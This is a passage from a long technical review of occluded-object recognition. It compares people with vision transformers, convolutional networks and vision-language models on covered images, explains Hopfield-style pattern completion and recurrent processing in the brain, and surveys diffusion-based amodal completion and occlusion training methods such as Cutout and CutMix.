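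One experiment compared Swin with five new participants on objects covered by solid grey boxes, upright grids or slanted lines. Swin nearly matched people when a box covered much of the object, but fell well behind with grids and lines. At 70–90% coverage, the difference between solid and diffuse occluders (the grids and lines) was about nine points, larger than the human lead in the main test. A second experiment, with another five participants, used regular patterns of squares between 1 and 16 pixels wide. For the same total area covered, squares of 4 pixels or less hurt Swin more, relative to people, than squares of 8 pixels or more. These estimates are rough because each experiment used 250 images.

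Kassaw and colleagues suggest that small occluders contaminate the patches that a transformer processes. If an image of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16, a solid block over the left half leaves 98 patches untouched, and the network can rely on those. A checkerboard of single pixels also covers half of the image, but it covers half of every patch. If the squares are instead 16 pixels wide and line up with the patches, 98 patches are again untouched. Maps of the image regions that a vision transformer weighted most heavily are consistent with this explanation. The model concentrated on the visible parts of the object when the squares were large, and much less so when they were small.

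Tiny specks also lowered accuracy the most in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025). CLIP is a type of model that learns from images paired with captions and can then classify a picture by finding the category name that fits it best, without further training. The researchers collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 vehicles, such as the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks, and covered them with grey in steps of 5% of the image. The grey took the form of a sliding edge, six vertical bars, randomly chosen grid squares, thin streaks to imitate rain, or dots up to three pixels wide to imitate snow.

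The score is the average accuracy over all coverage levels, divided by the accuracy on clear images. For one mid-sized model, it was 79% with the sliding edge, 81% with bars and 77% with grid squares, but 62% with rain and 60% with snow. At about 80% coverage, bars lowered the model's accuracy by 21.6 points and rain lowered it by 60.2.

Patch contamination can't be the whole explanation, because convolutional networks don't cut images into patches, yet they lose more accuracy. Van Woerden and colleagues compared a convolutional CLIP model with a transformer of similar size. Both were right on 34.8% of clear images. With snow, the convolutional model scored 38% and the transformer 60%. With the sliding edge, they scored 72% and 75%.

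Thin occluders also add edges all over the picture, and some networks may mistake these for features of the object. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) provide some evidence for this in *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, where they drew horizontal lines over about a quarter of each object. Standard convolutional networks did considerably better when the lines blended in with the object or the background than when they were black. The colour made little difference to transformers or to ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, and both were far more robust to the lines than standard networks like ResNet. Since ConvNeXt is convolutional, the weakness isn't inherent to convolutional networks.

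The vehicle study also shows how a ratio can mislead. Its snow score is a model's average accuracy under snow divided by its accuracy on clear images. When van Woerden and colleagues trained a new final layer on their vehicles, one model's accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its snow score fell from 54% to 36%, which they describe as a loss of robustness. Multiplying each score by the matching clear accuracy shows that the model had not become worse at naming vehicles in snow, since its average accuracy there was 30% before the extra training and 32% after it.

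### People against models

In older tests, people recognized partly hidden objects far better than networks did. *Beyond core object recognition* reports that a conventional convolutional network matched people only when nothing hid the object. Coggan and Tong cite an earlier measurement in which blacking out half of each image in random patches cut a network's accuracy from about 75% to under 1%.

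Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, found one of the widest gaps. They pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, over each of 500 vehicles, hiding 60–80% of the vehicle in most images. People were right 93.3% of the time. Three convolutional networks fell from about 90% or more on the same vehicles without the pasted objects to between 50.0% and 62.6%. The team's own model, which combines evidence from object parts, scored 67.0% on the covered vehicles.

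The human figure needs correcting because it leaves out 5,359 of about 25,000 answers. The 25 participants typed any name they liked, without knowing that there were only five categories, and the researchers discarded answers that fitted none of the categories or more than one. Counting all of those as wrong would lower human accuracy to about 73%, but that is too harsh, since a vague answer such as "vehicle" isn't exactly a mistake, and the models chose from a list of five. People were probably better than these networks, but how much better depends on how one treats the discarded answers.

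In more recent tests, the best models recognize covered objects more accurately than people do. In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) showed 27 people photographs behind circular masks that left between 7% and 100% of the image visible. Several of the 24 networks tested beat people on the covered images, most clearly those trained on images paired with text. One network trained on more than 100 million images without text did too, so the amount of training data may matter as much as language. The accuracy of networks trained on less data dropped steeply, and they often answered "clock" or "bottle", categories with features that resemble the circular masks. ResNet-50 made the same kind of error when it mistook scattered black squares for crossword puzzles.

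Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found an even larger lead for models. Two of the six distortions in their benchmark hide parts of the object, one with geometric shapes and the other with "stickers", small patches from other photographs. Nineteen people and 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, sorted the images into 16 categories.

| Test | Time to look | Share of object hidden | People (%) | Best model (%) |
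|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, pasted objects | Unlimited | Mostly 60–80% | 93.3 | 67.0 |
| IRUO, real obstructions | About 18 seconds to look and answer | More than 50% | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| LAION-C, geometric shapes | 2.5 seconds | 62–93% | 34.3 | 81.0 |
| LAION-C, stickers | 2.5 seconds | 66–92% | 29.1 | 53.4 |

People are more accurate than models when they have plenty of time, but less accurate when they don't. Participants in Tousi and colleagues' experiment saw each picture for a fifth of a second, which the researchers note probably kept them from using context. But the tests with short viewing times also used newer models and more artificial obstructions, so time alone can't explain why models did better in them.

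Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that some models also relied on bits of visible background, since the stickers cover almost the entire picture at the highest levels. A model that recognises a boat from the surrounding water can be right even when the boat is hidden, but would fail if the boat were on a trailer. Zhu and colleagues used unrelated objects and heavy covering, which discouraged this shortcut.

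People can fall far short of the best accuracy that a distorted picture allows. In the LAION-C study, one model scored 89.8% on the geometric shapes after training on the distortions, while the best of the 19 people scored 40.4%. The pictures therefore contained much more usable information than people extracted in 2.5 seconds. So the small gap between people and Swin on IRUO doesn't prove that little accuracy is left to gain.

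People and models with similar scores can also make different mistakes. Li, Klein and colleagues used a measure that is 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 when their failures overlap no more than by chance. Between people and models, it ranged from about 0 to 0.4. In Tousi and colleagues' test, the two models whose confusions most resembled people's agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with one another. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) adds that claims of human-level performance often rest on fixed lists of labels, an advantage that Zhu and colleagues' participants didn't have.

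### Noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a standard test for sensor degradation, in 2019. It adds noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths. Networks trained on clean photographs used to do badly on it. Li, Klein and colleagues report that recent models mostly stay near or above 60% accuracy and lose little as the corruption grows stronger.

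Part of this progress comes from the models' training data. Image collections from the web contain many blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures, so a blurred photograph is hardly a covariate shift any more for a model trained on them. The researchers easily found close matches for ImageNet-C's corruptions in one such collection. Using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of feature vectors, they found that ImageNet-C was about 40 from that collection and their own LAION-C about 70.

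LAION-C uses distortions that rarely occur online. Besides shapes and stickers, it includes pictures rebuilt as mosaics, shifted strips with false colours, bent vertical lines, and a checkerboard of strong brightness changes. Averaged over all six, the best model scored 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 19.9%. Models led on geometric shapes and had a large advantage on brightness changes, where one reached 98.6% against 63.4% for the best person. People did slightly better than models on mosaics. Model rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C agreed only moderately, so resistance to familiar corruptions only partly predicts resistance to new ones.

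Some vision scientists still describe networks as brittle. *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, a review, argues that noise, blur and occlusion readily expose weaknesses that people don't have. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, start from the observation that convolutional networks often fail on degraded pictures. The LAION-C scores are consistent with both views because they range from 19.9% to 67.5%, a much wider span than the gap between people and either the best or the worst model in the top half. General claims about networks are therefore not very informative unless they specify the networks' size and training data.

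### Tests of newer models

None of these scores describes the strongest models of late 2026, because Swin dates from 2021 and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. Recent benchmarks cover newer vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, but they mostly measure skills other than naming a covered object.

*BRUCE* (2026) tests such models on science questions with increasingly corrupted images. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-8B, were consistently among the most robust, although the second has about a ninth as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on one set of chemistry questions even with clean images. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the questions, but a problem with the format or marking of the answers seems at least as likely, because the questions are multiple-choice and guessing should score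 above zero. Either way, the result can't show how corruption affects accuracy, because the score had no room to fall.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also finds that robustness doesn't simply increase with the number of parameters. Van Woerden and colleagues found that larger models handled covering better, but only within the same model family. Across families, a model with 320 million parameters and a newer training method averaged 71.8%, close to the 72.0% of a model almost six times its size.

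Accuracy on clean images largely predicted robustness in IRUO, but whether it does so in vision-language models is less clear. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions in which the two were only weakly correlated. IRUO's networks all trained on the same whole objects for the same task, whereas vision-language models differ in their data, image resolution and much else, which may weaken the correlation. The definition of robustness also matters, because a model with higher accuracy on clean images has more accuracy to lose.

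Questions about the covering appear harder for models than naming the object. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on questions such as whether a bottle was partly hidden and what the whole object looked like. Three people did much better than any of the models, and many models scored close to chance when asked whether an object was partly hidden.

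For robots, the drop in accuracy depends on which object is hidden. In the simulated tasks of *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), models that turn images and instructions into movements had to pick up an object and put it in a container. Most failed more often when an obstruction partly hid the object than when it hid the container, because grasping an object takes more precision than placing it in a container.

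## Can a system fill in what is missing?

A system could avoid many errors with partly hidden objects if it restored the missing part before naming the object. Simple memory networks can restore a stored pattern from a fragment, and the human brain seems to do something similar. Recent image generators can draw the hidden part of a photographed object convincingly. The added part is based mostly on what the system has learned from other examples, so it can look right without matching the actual object.

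### Completing a stored pattern

An associative memory returns a whole stored pattern when it receives part of one. The best-known design is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It has *N* units, each with the value 1 or −1, and a connection between every pair. A pattern is a list of *N* such values, for example one for each pixel of a black-and-white picture.

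To store a pattern *p*, the network sets the weight between units *i* and *j* to *w_ij* = *p_i p_j*. The weight is 1 if the two units have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they have opposite values. To store several patterns, the network adds up the weights computed for each one.

Recall starts from an incomplete or faulty pattern and updates one unit at a time. Unit *i* receives the input *h_i* = Σ_j *w_ij s_j*, where *s_j* is the current value of unit *j* and the sum covers all the other units. The unit becomes 1 if the input is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if it is zero. Updating continues until no unit changes.

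This process always ends, because each change lowers a quantity called the energy, *E* = −½ Σ_i Σ_j *w_ij s_i s_j*. (The ½ corrects for the double sum counting every pair twice.) When unit *i* changes from *s_i* to *s_i*′, the energy changes by −(*s_i*′ − *s_i*)*h_i*. The unit always moves in the direction of its input, so the energy falls. The network has finitely many states, so it must reach one where no update can lower the energy. Such a state is called an attractor.

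Suppose a network of six units stores the single pattern (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1). The table shows what happens when recall starts with two units blanked (set to 0) and when it starts with four units flipped to the wrong value.

| Stage | Two units blanked | Energy | Four units flipped | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | −6 | (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| After one change | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 0) | −10 | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1) | −5 |
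| After two changes | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1) | −15 | (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1) | −15 |

In the blanked version, the fifth unit receives an input of −4, because all four known units push it towards −1. The sixth then receives −5, and the pattern is complete. In the flipped version, the first two units still have their correct values, but the four wrong units outweigh them, and the network ends in the stored pattern with every value reversed. This reversed state was never stored, yet its energy is as low as the stored pattern's, because reversing every sign leaves each product *s_i s_j* unchanged. If only two units had been flipped, the network would have corrected them. With three flipped, the outcome depends on which unit updates first.

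Blanked units, which are like evidence marked as missing, do much less harm than flipped units, which are like misleading evidence. The network can recover the stored pattern even from one correct unit and five blanks. But successful completion proves little, since a network with one memory returns that memory or its mirror image for any input that isn't entirely blank.

When a network stores more than one pattern, the patterns interfere with each other. Suppose a network of *N* units stores *K* random patterns and is in one of them. That pattern pushes each unit towards its correct value with a strength of *N* − 1, while the other patterns add random noise with a typical size of √((*N* − 1)(*K* − 1)). The limit is about 0.138*N* patterns, or 138 for a network of 1,000 units. At this limit, the push is only about 2.7 times the typical noise, so a fraction of a percent of the units flip. Each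 flip adds to the noise in the other units, and beyond the limit the errors multiply until recall fails. The limit is even lower for real categories, such as jugs and mugs, because they are more alike than random patterns.

Interference also creates false memories, called spurious states. One kind is a blend of three stored patterns in which each unit takes the value that at least two of them share. If the patterns are random, the blend matches each of them on about three-quarters of the units, and the network can settle into the blend even though it never stored it. The number of spurious states can grow exponentially with the number of stored patterns.

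### Larger memories and ambiguous objects

Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield greatly increased the capacity in 2016 by changing the energy so that close matches count for much more than loose ones. In later versions, known as modern Hopfield networks, the units can take any value and the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of units. If the current state is *q* and the stored patterns are *x_1*, *x_2* and so on, one update is

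*q*_new = Σ_k *a_k x_k*, where the weights *a_k* are the softmax of *β x_k · q*.

The network compares its state with every stored pattern and averages the patterns, giving closer matches more weight. The number *β* sets how strongly the closest match dominates.

Attention, the step in a transformer that combines information from different tokens, uses almost the same formula as the modern Hopfield network. It compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the others, applies softmax, and averages the tokens' "values" with the resulting weights. In the modern Hopfield network, the stored patterns serve as both keys and values. A vision transformer's attention compares patches of the same image with one another, so the similarity doesn't mean that it completes objects from stored patterns.

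A larger memory doesn't help when the visible evidence fits two memories equally well. In the jug example, 1 marks a part that is present and −1 a part that is absent, in the order handle, rim, spout, base. The jug is then (1, 1, 1, 1), the mug (1, 1, −1, 1) and the bowl (−1, 1, −1, 1). If a box hides the spout and the system marks it as unknown, the input is (1, 1, 0, 1). With *β* = 2, jug and mug each get a weight of 0.495 and bowl gets 0.009. The first update moves the spout only from 0 to −0.01. After ten updates it is at −0.96, and the network has settled on the mug without receiving any new evidence about the spout. The bowl's small weight broke the tie, because a bowl has no spout either.

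### Extra time in the brain

In a feedforward network, signals pass through each layer once, from the image to the object's name. A recurrent network also has loops, in which a layer receives signals from itself (lateral connections) or from later layers (top-down connections). These loops allow the network's answer to change over several steps. Hopfield networks are recurrent, while most image classifiers are feedforward. The brain has both lateral and top-down connections, and several studies have concluded that people need these loops to recognize partly hidden objects.

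Part of the evidence is that the brain takes longer to process partly hidden objects. In the experiment behind *Beyond core object recognition*, 15 people saw pictures for 34 milliseconds each while sensors recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. The researchers trained classifiers to identify the object from these recordings. With whole objects, the classifiers began to succeed 79 ms after the picture appeared and did best at 139 ms. With 60% of the object covered, the times were 123 ms and 199 ms. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) gives a delay of about 50 to 100 ms across many experiments. (This is a different Kang from the one whose team studied networks that revert to a constant.) The first wave of signals can reach the higher visual areas within about 100 ms, so researchers often attribute later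 activity to loops.

Another method, backward masking, briefly shows a picture and then replaces it with a high-contrast noise pattern in the same place. By then the first wave of signals has moved on, but many researchers believe that the noise disrupts any further processing in loops. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, applied this method to 325 objects, showing only randomly chosen parts of each. Without the noise, people recognized the objects well even when most of an object was missing. Adding the noise sharply reduced their accuracy at viewing times of up to 100 ms, whereas for whole objects it reduced accuracy only at the shortest viewing times. In the experiment with magnetic recordings, masking had no significant effect on whole objects, but it removed the late peak in the signals for covered ones.

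Tang and colleagues also linked the two effects image by image, using recordings from two electrodes that surgeons had placed in the brains of people with epilepsy. Pictures that produced later responses tended to be the ones that masking made harder for a separate group of 33 people. The correlation was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Responses also tended to come later for pictures whose feature vectors, in a feedforward network called AlexNet, were further from the average of the whole objects in their category. This would be expected if the brain worked like an attractor network and needed more steps to pull a distant pattern back to a stored one, but these correlations were only about 0.3.

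To test whether such a mechanism could work, the team added Hopfield-style connections to AlexNet's last feature layer, with one attractor for each whole object. The network then regained much of the accuracy it had lost on incomplete objects. Because the memory already held each whole object, the experiment shows that attractors can complete known objects, but not that they help with unfamiliar ones.

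Networks that learn their own recurrent connections don't need stored answers. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small networks to name computer-drawn digits partly covered by scattered digit fragments. With the heaviest covering, the best recurrent network was wrong on 9.3% of the images and the best feedforward network on 29.6%. The advantage wasn't specific to covered objects. The researchers had expected recurrent connections not to help against plain random noise, but with the strongest noise the best recurrent network was wrong on 8.7% of the images and the best feedforward network on 17.4%. When four or five digits overlapped and the networks had to name them all, a feedforward network with larger filters beat the recurrent network whose only recurrent connections were top-down.

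Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, found a similar advantage with handwritten digits, clothes and three-dimensional household objects. Over successive steps, the networks' internal response to a covered object moved closer to the response to the same object uncovered, and the networks corrected some of their wrong first answers. The loops had a side effect, hysteresis: the answer to an ambiguous image depends on what the network processed just before it. In a camera system, hysteresis could carry a mistake from one frame into the next.

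None of this establishes that recognizing hidden objects requires loops. A delay does not show what the brain does in the extra time, and Thielen, Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, conclude from the varied timings in the literature that feedforward and recurrent processing are probably both involved. The comparisons between networks also gave the recurrent ones an advantage. Tang and colleagues trained their feedforward networks only on whole objects, because people could recognize incomplete versions of new shapes without practice, but this leaves open what a feedforward network could learn from covered examples. Spoerer and colleagues used networks with only two hidden layers. The recurrent model in *Beyond core object recognition* is equivalent to a very deep feedforward network if its repeated steps are laid out as separate layers, and the paper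 does not rule out that much deeper feedforward networks would do as well.

Stronger evidence that loops in the brain complete patterns comes from illusory contours, which are edges an observer sees where the image has none. In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025), researchers used light to activate neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to such contours. This was enough to produce the wider pattern of activity that represents the contour, even with no visual input. The brain may also use such loops when objects are in plain view, since *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) cites evidence that recurrent activity contributes to recognizing them.

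### Recurrence or depth

Kang, Midler and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training 23 network designs on partly covered objects. Each image showed two items from a standard collection of small greyscale pictures, drawn from T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots. The items were at random angles, and the front one hid 50% to 75% of the one behind. In the main task, a network had to name both items.

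Recurrent networks did better than feedforward networks with the same number of layers. But a feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers did better than most of the recurrent ones and nearly as well as the best, which ran for ten steps. Computational depth predicted accuracy much better than the number of weights, which was a poor guide. Depth is roughly the number of times in a row that a network transforms its input. For a feedforward network this is the number of layers, and for a recurrent network it is the number of layers plus the number of repeated steps. Accuracy rose with depth up to about eight and then levelled off.

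A network can therefore gain depth through either loops or extra layers. Forcing some layers of the deep feedforward network to share weights, as the steps of a recurrent network do, slightly reduced its accuracy, so repeating the same computation has no special benefit. But recurrent networks can reach a given accuracy with far fewer weights because they reuse them.

The experiment also tested for "explaining away". In probability theory, this means that finding one cause of an observation makes other causes less likely. In the jug example, a box in front of the spout explains why the spout can't be seen, so the missing spout no longer counts against the object being a jug. The test compared networks that had to name only the item behind with networks that also had to name the front item. Recurrent networks named the front item one step earlier, and nearly all of them then named the item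 behind more accurately than their counterparts that named only that item. Feedforward networks, which gave both names at once, were slightly worse at naming the item behind when they also had to name the front one.

Having an extra task to learn can't explain this gain, because naming the hidden item first did not help recurrent networks name the fully visible one. Networks that named the front item first were also better at naming the item behind than otherwise identical networks that named them in the reverse order. In another test, the team replaced a recurrent network's internal state after its first step with the state produced by an image that had the same item behind but a different one in front. The network then named the hidden item much less accurately, while its answers for the front item hardly changed. It was evidently using information about the front item to interpret what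 lay behind.

Explaining away doesn't require loops either. Feedforward networks built to name the front item at a middle layer and the hidden item at a later one were better at naming the hidden item than networks with the reverse order, even though both named the hidden item at the same depth. The advantage therefore comes from identifying the occluder before finishing with the object behind it. Recurrent networks did this without special wiring, but only because the task required them to name the front item first.

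Naming the occluder first also helped a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, which the team tested on realistic computer-generated rooms with objects from ten categories. The benefit shrank as the network ran for more steps but did not disappear.

The researchers then looked for explaining away in people. In each trial of an online experiment, participants saw a single object, then a scene in which one object partly covered another, and named the covered one. The single object was either the covering object from the scene or a random one. After seeing the covering object, people were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% after a random object, and they answered about 40 ms sooner. The effect appeared at low, medium and high levels of covering. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that people recognize an object better when a visible black surface covers part of it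 than when that part is missing, which also fits explaining away.

The human result is weaker than the results from networks. Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the checks on attention and response time, and the difference was only four points. Ordinary priming, in which people respond more readily to something they have just seen, should have drawn them towards the wrong object, so it can't easily explain the improvement. But people may have spent less time on an occluder they already knew and more on the object behind it, without using the occluder to explain the missing parts.

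Kang, Midler and colleagues also built a network that draws the hidden item. It receives the covered image and a separate picture of the item in front, and refines its drawing over five steps. Given these drawings, a classifier that had never trained on covered images named the items almost as accurately as one that had trained on covered images and was given those directly. The drawings became much worse when the hidden item was shifted or rotated. Networks that only had to name the item handled these changes well, so restoring an object's appearance seems to be harder than naming it.

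### Drawing the hidden part of a photograph

People automatically fill in the hidden parts of objects. Thielen and colleagues describe this process, called amodal completion, as perceiving an object as whole although something hides part of it. "Amodal" means that the hidden part doesn't appear in any of the senses. Someone who looks at a cat behind a chair doesn't see the middle of the cat but takes it to be there. Babies do this by about four months of age.

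In computing, amodal completion means working out the shape of the hidden part of an object, or producing a picture of it. Most current systems use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The system keeps the visible part of the object fixed and uses the model to generate only the region where the rest could be. It typically outlines the visible part, finds the things in front of it, marks the region to fill and writes a short description of the object to guide the model.

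The generator needs an estimate of how far the object extends. If a large sofa hides the end of a cat's tail, the region behind the sofa is much bigger than the tail, and the model may fill the extra space with something else. To avoid this, *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (Yun and Yang, 2026) uses GPT-4o to propose three boxes around the whole object, from tight to loose. The generator starts with the tightest box and moves to a larger one if the object it has drawn touches the edge of the box.

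The researchers scored the results by overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. On one set of everyday photographs, estimating the object's size raised the average overlap with the reference outlines from 74.8% to 85.6%. Detailed descriptions of the hidden part didn't raise it further, and trying several boxes brought it to 86.3%. Overlap doesn't measure colour or texture, so it can't show most of what a description might contribute.

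In *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use several language models to plan the completion before the generator draws anything. One lists the objects in front of the target, another estimates how far the target continues beyond the edge of the photograph, and a third checks for occluders the others missed. Earlier systems often extended an object in stages, so a small mistake at one stage grew in the next. Planning first lets the generator draw the object in one pass. When the team removed the estimate of how far the object continues, the share of completions that an automatic judge rated as whole fell from 65% to 46%, while removing the written description hardly changed it.

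Video can supply evidence about the hidden part of an object because the camera may have recorded it earlier. *REVEAL* (Tran, Bounsavy and Le, 2026) estimates how each pixel moves from one frame to the next and uses this motion to carry the object's visible outline forward, which can include parts that have just been covered. With 20–40% of the object hidden, this raised the overlap with the true outline from 88.0% to 90.7%. A generator guided by a description such as "a grey rhinoceros" still fills in the colours and textures, so it could easily omit a scar on the animal's covered side.

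### Plausible completions and true ones

Scoring a completion is difficult because an ordinary photograph doesn't show the hidden part of the object. Many researchers have therefore compared the finished picture with the visible part. Fan and colleagues point out that a system gets a perfect score on this test by adding nothing. In their example, an untouched fragment of a teddy bear scored best and a convincing whole bear scored worst. One competing system often failed to produce any completion. When the team counted the unchanged input as the system's answer in those cases, its average error on a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.450 to 0.153, although people judged only 16% of its results to be complete.

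Their alternative is to have a vision-language model judge whether the object looks whole and whether the new part fits the old. The model's ratings correlated moderately with those of 50 people, at about 0.5. People preferred the team's own completions in 72% of comparisons among four systems. But the participants, like the model, saw only the covered photograph and the completions, so they could judge only how plausible the completions looked.

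The team also tested the automatic ratings on 300 images of whole objects that had been artificially covered, so that completions could be compared with the real object. The correlations between the ratings and various measures of closeness to the real object ranged from 0.04 to 0.49. Plausible completions were therefore somewhat more likely to be accurate, but the rating was a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular completion.

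Overlap scores have a related weakness. In two of the three photograph collections that Yun and Yang used, people drew the reference outlines, guessing where the hidden edges ran, so a system can score well there by guessing as people do. In the third collection, the outlines came from three-dimensional models of the scenes. For objects more than half hidden, the average overlap was 75% and 67% in the collections with human outlines, but 52% in the third. This gap may partly reflect different scenes and some noise in the three-dimensional data, but similar wrong guesses by people and machines would also produce it.

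Another test measures how often a classifier correctly names the completed object. With Yun and Yang's completions, accuracy rose from 34.0% to 45.1% on partly covered objects, and from 21.1% to 40.0% on objects whose visible parts were in separate pieces. The gain is useful, but completion doesn't recover lost information about the object. An ideal observer with the same background knowledge could do just as well from the original image, so the gain shows that the classifier had used the visible parts poorly. Some of the gain may also come from a language model, which names the object's category and can pass that name to the generator. If the language model labels a jug as a mug, the generator may draw a perfect mug, and the classifier will then give the same wrong label.

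For videos with real obstructions, Tran and colleagues had no true outlines to compare with, so they measured how well each completion matched a written description and asked viewers which they preferred. Their system received 71% of the votes.

Hidden parts often have several reasonable completions. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a cat partly hidden by a sofa could be sleeping, sitting or stretching. Their system has a language model list such possibilities, each with a confidence, and then draws the most likely one unless the user asks for others. This makes the uncertainty visible, but the confidences are the model's own estimates. Language models also tend to add things that usually occur together. In two of Yun and Yang's failures, the description meant to guide the generator mentioned a microphone and slices of fruit that weren't in the picture. A system could guess wrongly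 at missing letters on a sign in the same way. People can also perceive hidden parts that don't exist, and Thielen and colleagues note that some magic tricks depend on this.

The problem is most serious for damage, because a generator that has learned what objects usually look like tends to draw them intact. Suppose a clamp hides part of every item on a production line, and 5% of the items have a crack under the clamp. If the generator always draws an unbroken surface, every picture may look convincing, but 5% of them are wrong and nothing in the pictures shows which. Drawing a crack at random in 5% of the pictures would match the true frequency but make 9.5% of the pictures wrong, because the generator would miss 95% of the real cracks and add cracks to 5% of the sound items. If a cracked item and a sound one look the same outside the clamp, the generator cannot tell them apart from that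 view. An inspector would need an image from before the clamp closed, or a view from another side.

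## Which training methods and model designs help?

A classifier can identify a partly hidden object without reconstructing the hidden part if it uses the visible parts well and ignores whatever covers the rest. Training on partly covered images helps if the artificial obstructions resemble those in the images the system will receive in use. Transformers work well with large, solid obstructions and less well with fine ones. Models that separate the object from the obstruction have produced the largest gains, but mostly on vehicles and often with artificial obstructions. Adjusting a trained model to the images it receives in use helps much more with noise than with obstructions.

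### Training on covered images

A network that recognizes cats mainly by their faces fails when a cushion hides the face. If engineers cover random parts of the training images, the network has to learn other cues, such as the tail and paws. Cutout blanks a random square, and Hide-and-Seek hides random regions. Both keep the original label. CutMix pastes in a piece of another image and divides the label by area, so a picture that is 70% cat photo and 30% dog photo has the target 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog".

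Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect on photographs of vehicles behind real obstructions. They trained the convolutional network VGG-16 on pictures of whole vehicles, and on the same pictures with either Cutout or their own method, CutPaste, which covers the training objects with white, noisy and textured boxes and with objects from other photographs. The table also includes their part-based model, CompositionalNet.

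| Accuracy behind real obstructions (%) | Whole | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 |
| VGG-16 with Cutout | 99.3 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 75.3 |
| VGG-16 with CutPaste | 99.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
| CompositionalNet | 99.4 | 95.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| CompositionalNet with CutPaste | 99.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 |

For the most heavily covered vehicles (the last column), Cutout raised VGG-16's accuracy by 12 points and CutPaste raised it by 18, with no loss on whole vehicles. That column covers only 73 images, so an 18-point gain means 13 more images classified correctly, but the three VGG-16 rows rank in the same order at every level of covering.

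CutMix did less well on IRUO, the benchmark of real obstructions in video. Kassaw and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, from 49.6% to 48.0% on objects more than half hidden by real things. It raised the same network's accuracy on objects behind zebra-striped boxes from 26.7% to 48.4%. The results may differ because the striped boxes resemble CutMix's pasted rectangles more than a hedge or a passing animal does. CutMix's divided labels may also suit the task poorly, because they train a network to identify everything in the picture in proportion to its area, whereas only the partly hidden object counts as correct in the test.

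Another method, Deep Feature Augmentation, adds the effect of occlusion to a network's feature vectors instead of its images. Its inventors reported better accuracy on occluded objects, but they used the same artificial occluders in training and testing. Kassaw and colleagues used different occluders in training and testing, and found no gain on real obstructions (47.9% accuracy with the method, 49.6% without it).

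*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of gait recognition (identifying people by how they walk), points out that nobody can train a model on every possible obstruction. It therefore tests models on kinds of covering they have not seen. In one test, models trained on people whose upper or lower body is hidden must recognize people whose middle is hidden. Adding a new kind of covering later can take fairly little extra training. In *MimicGait* (2025), a network that had trained for 180,000 steps needed about 20,000 more, or 11%, before its training error levelled off on a new kind. Developers still have to know what the new kind is and collect or simulate examples of it.

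### Transformers and masked pretraining

A vision transformer can learn to give covered patches little weight in attention, its softmax-weighted averaging of patches. Suppose the average for a patch showing a car's wheel includes two other visible patches of the car, which score 3 each, and two covered patches, which score 0 each. The covered patches together get a weight of 2/(2*e*³ + 2), or about 0.05, compared with 0.5 in a plain average. If the covering is leafy and its patches also score 3, their combined weight rises to 0.5. Attention therefore helps only if the network has learned to tell the covering from the object.

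The standard early evidence on model design comes from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021). Its PatchDrop test divides each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a grid of patches, typically 14 by 14, and removes some at random, from the main object or from the background. DeiT transformers lost less accuracy than the convolutional network ResNet-50. However, the missing areas lined up exactly with the transformers' patches, which real obstructions rarely do.

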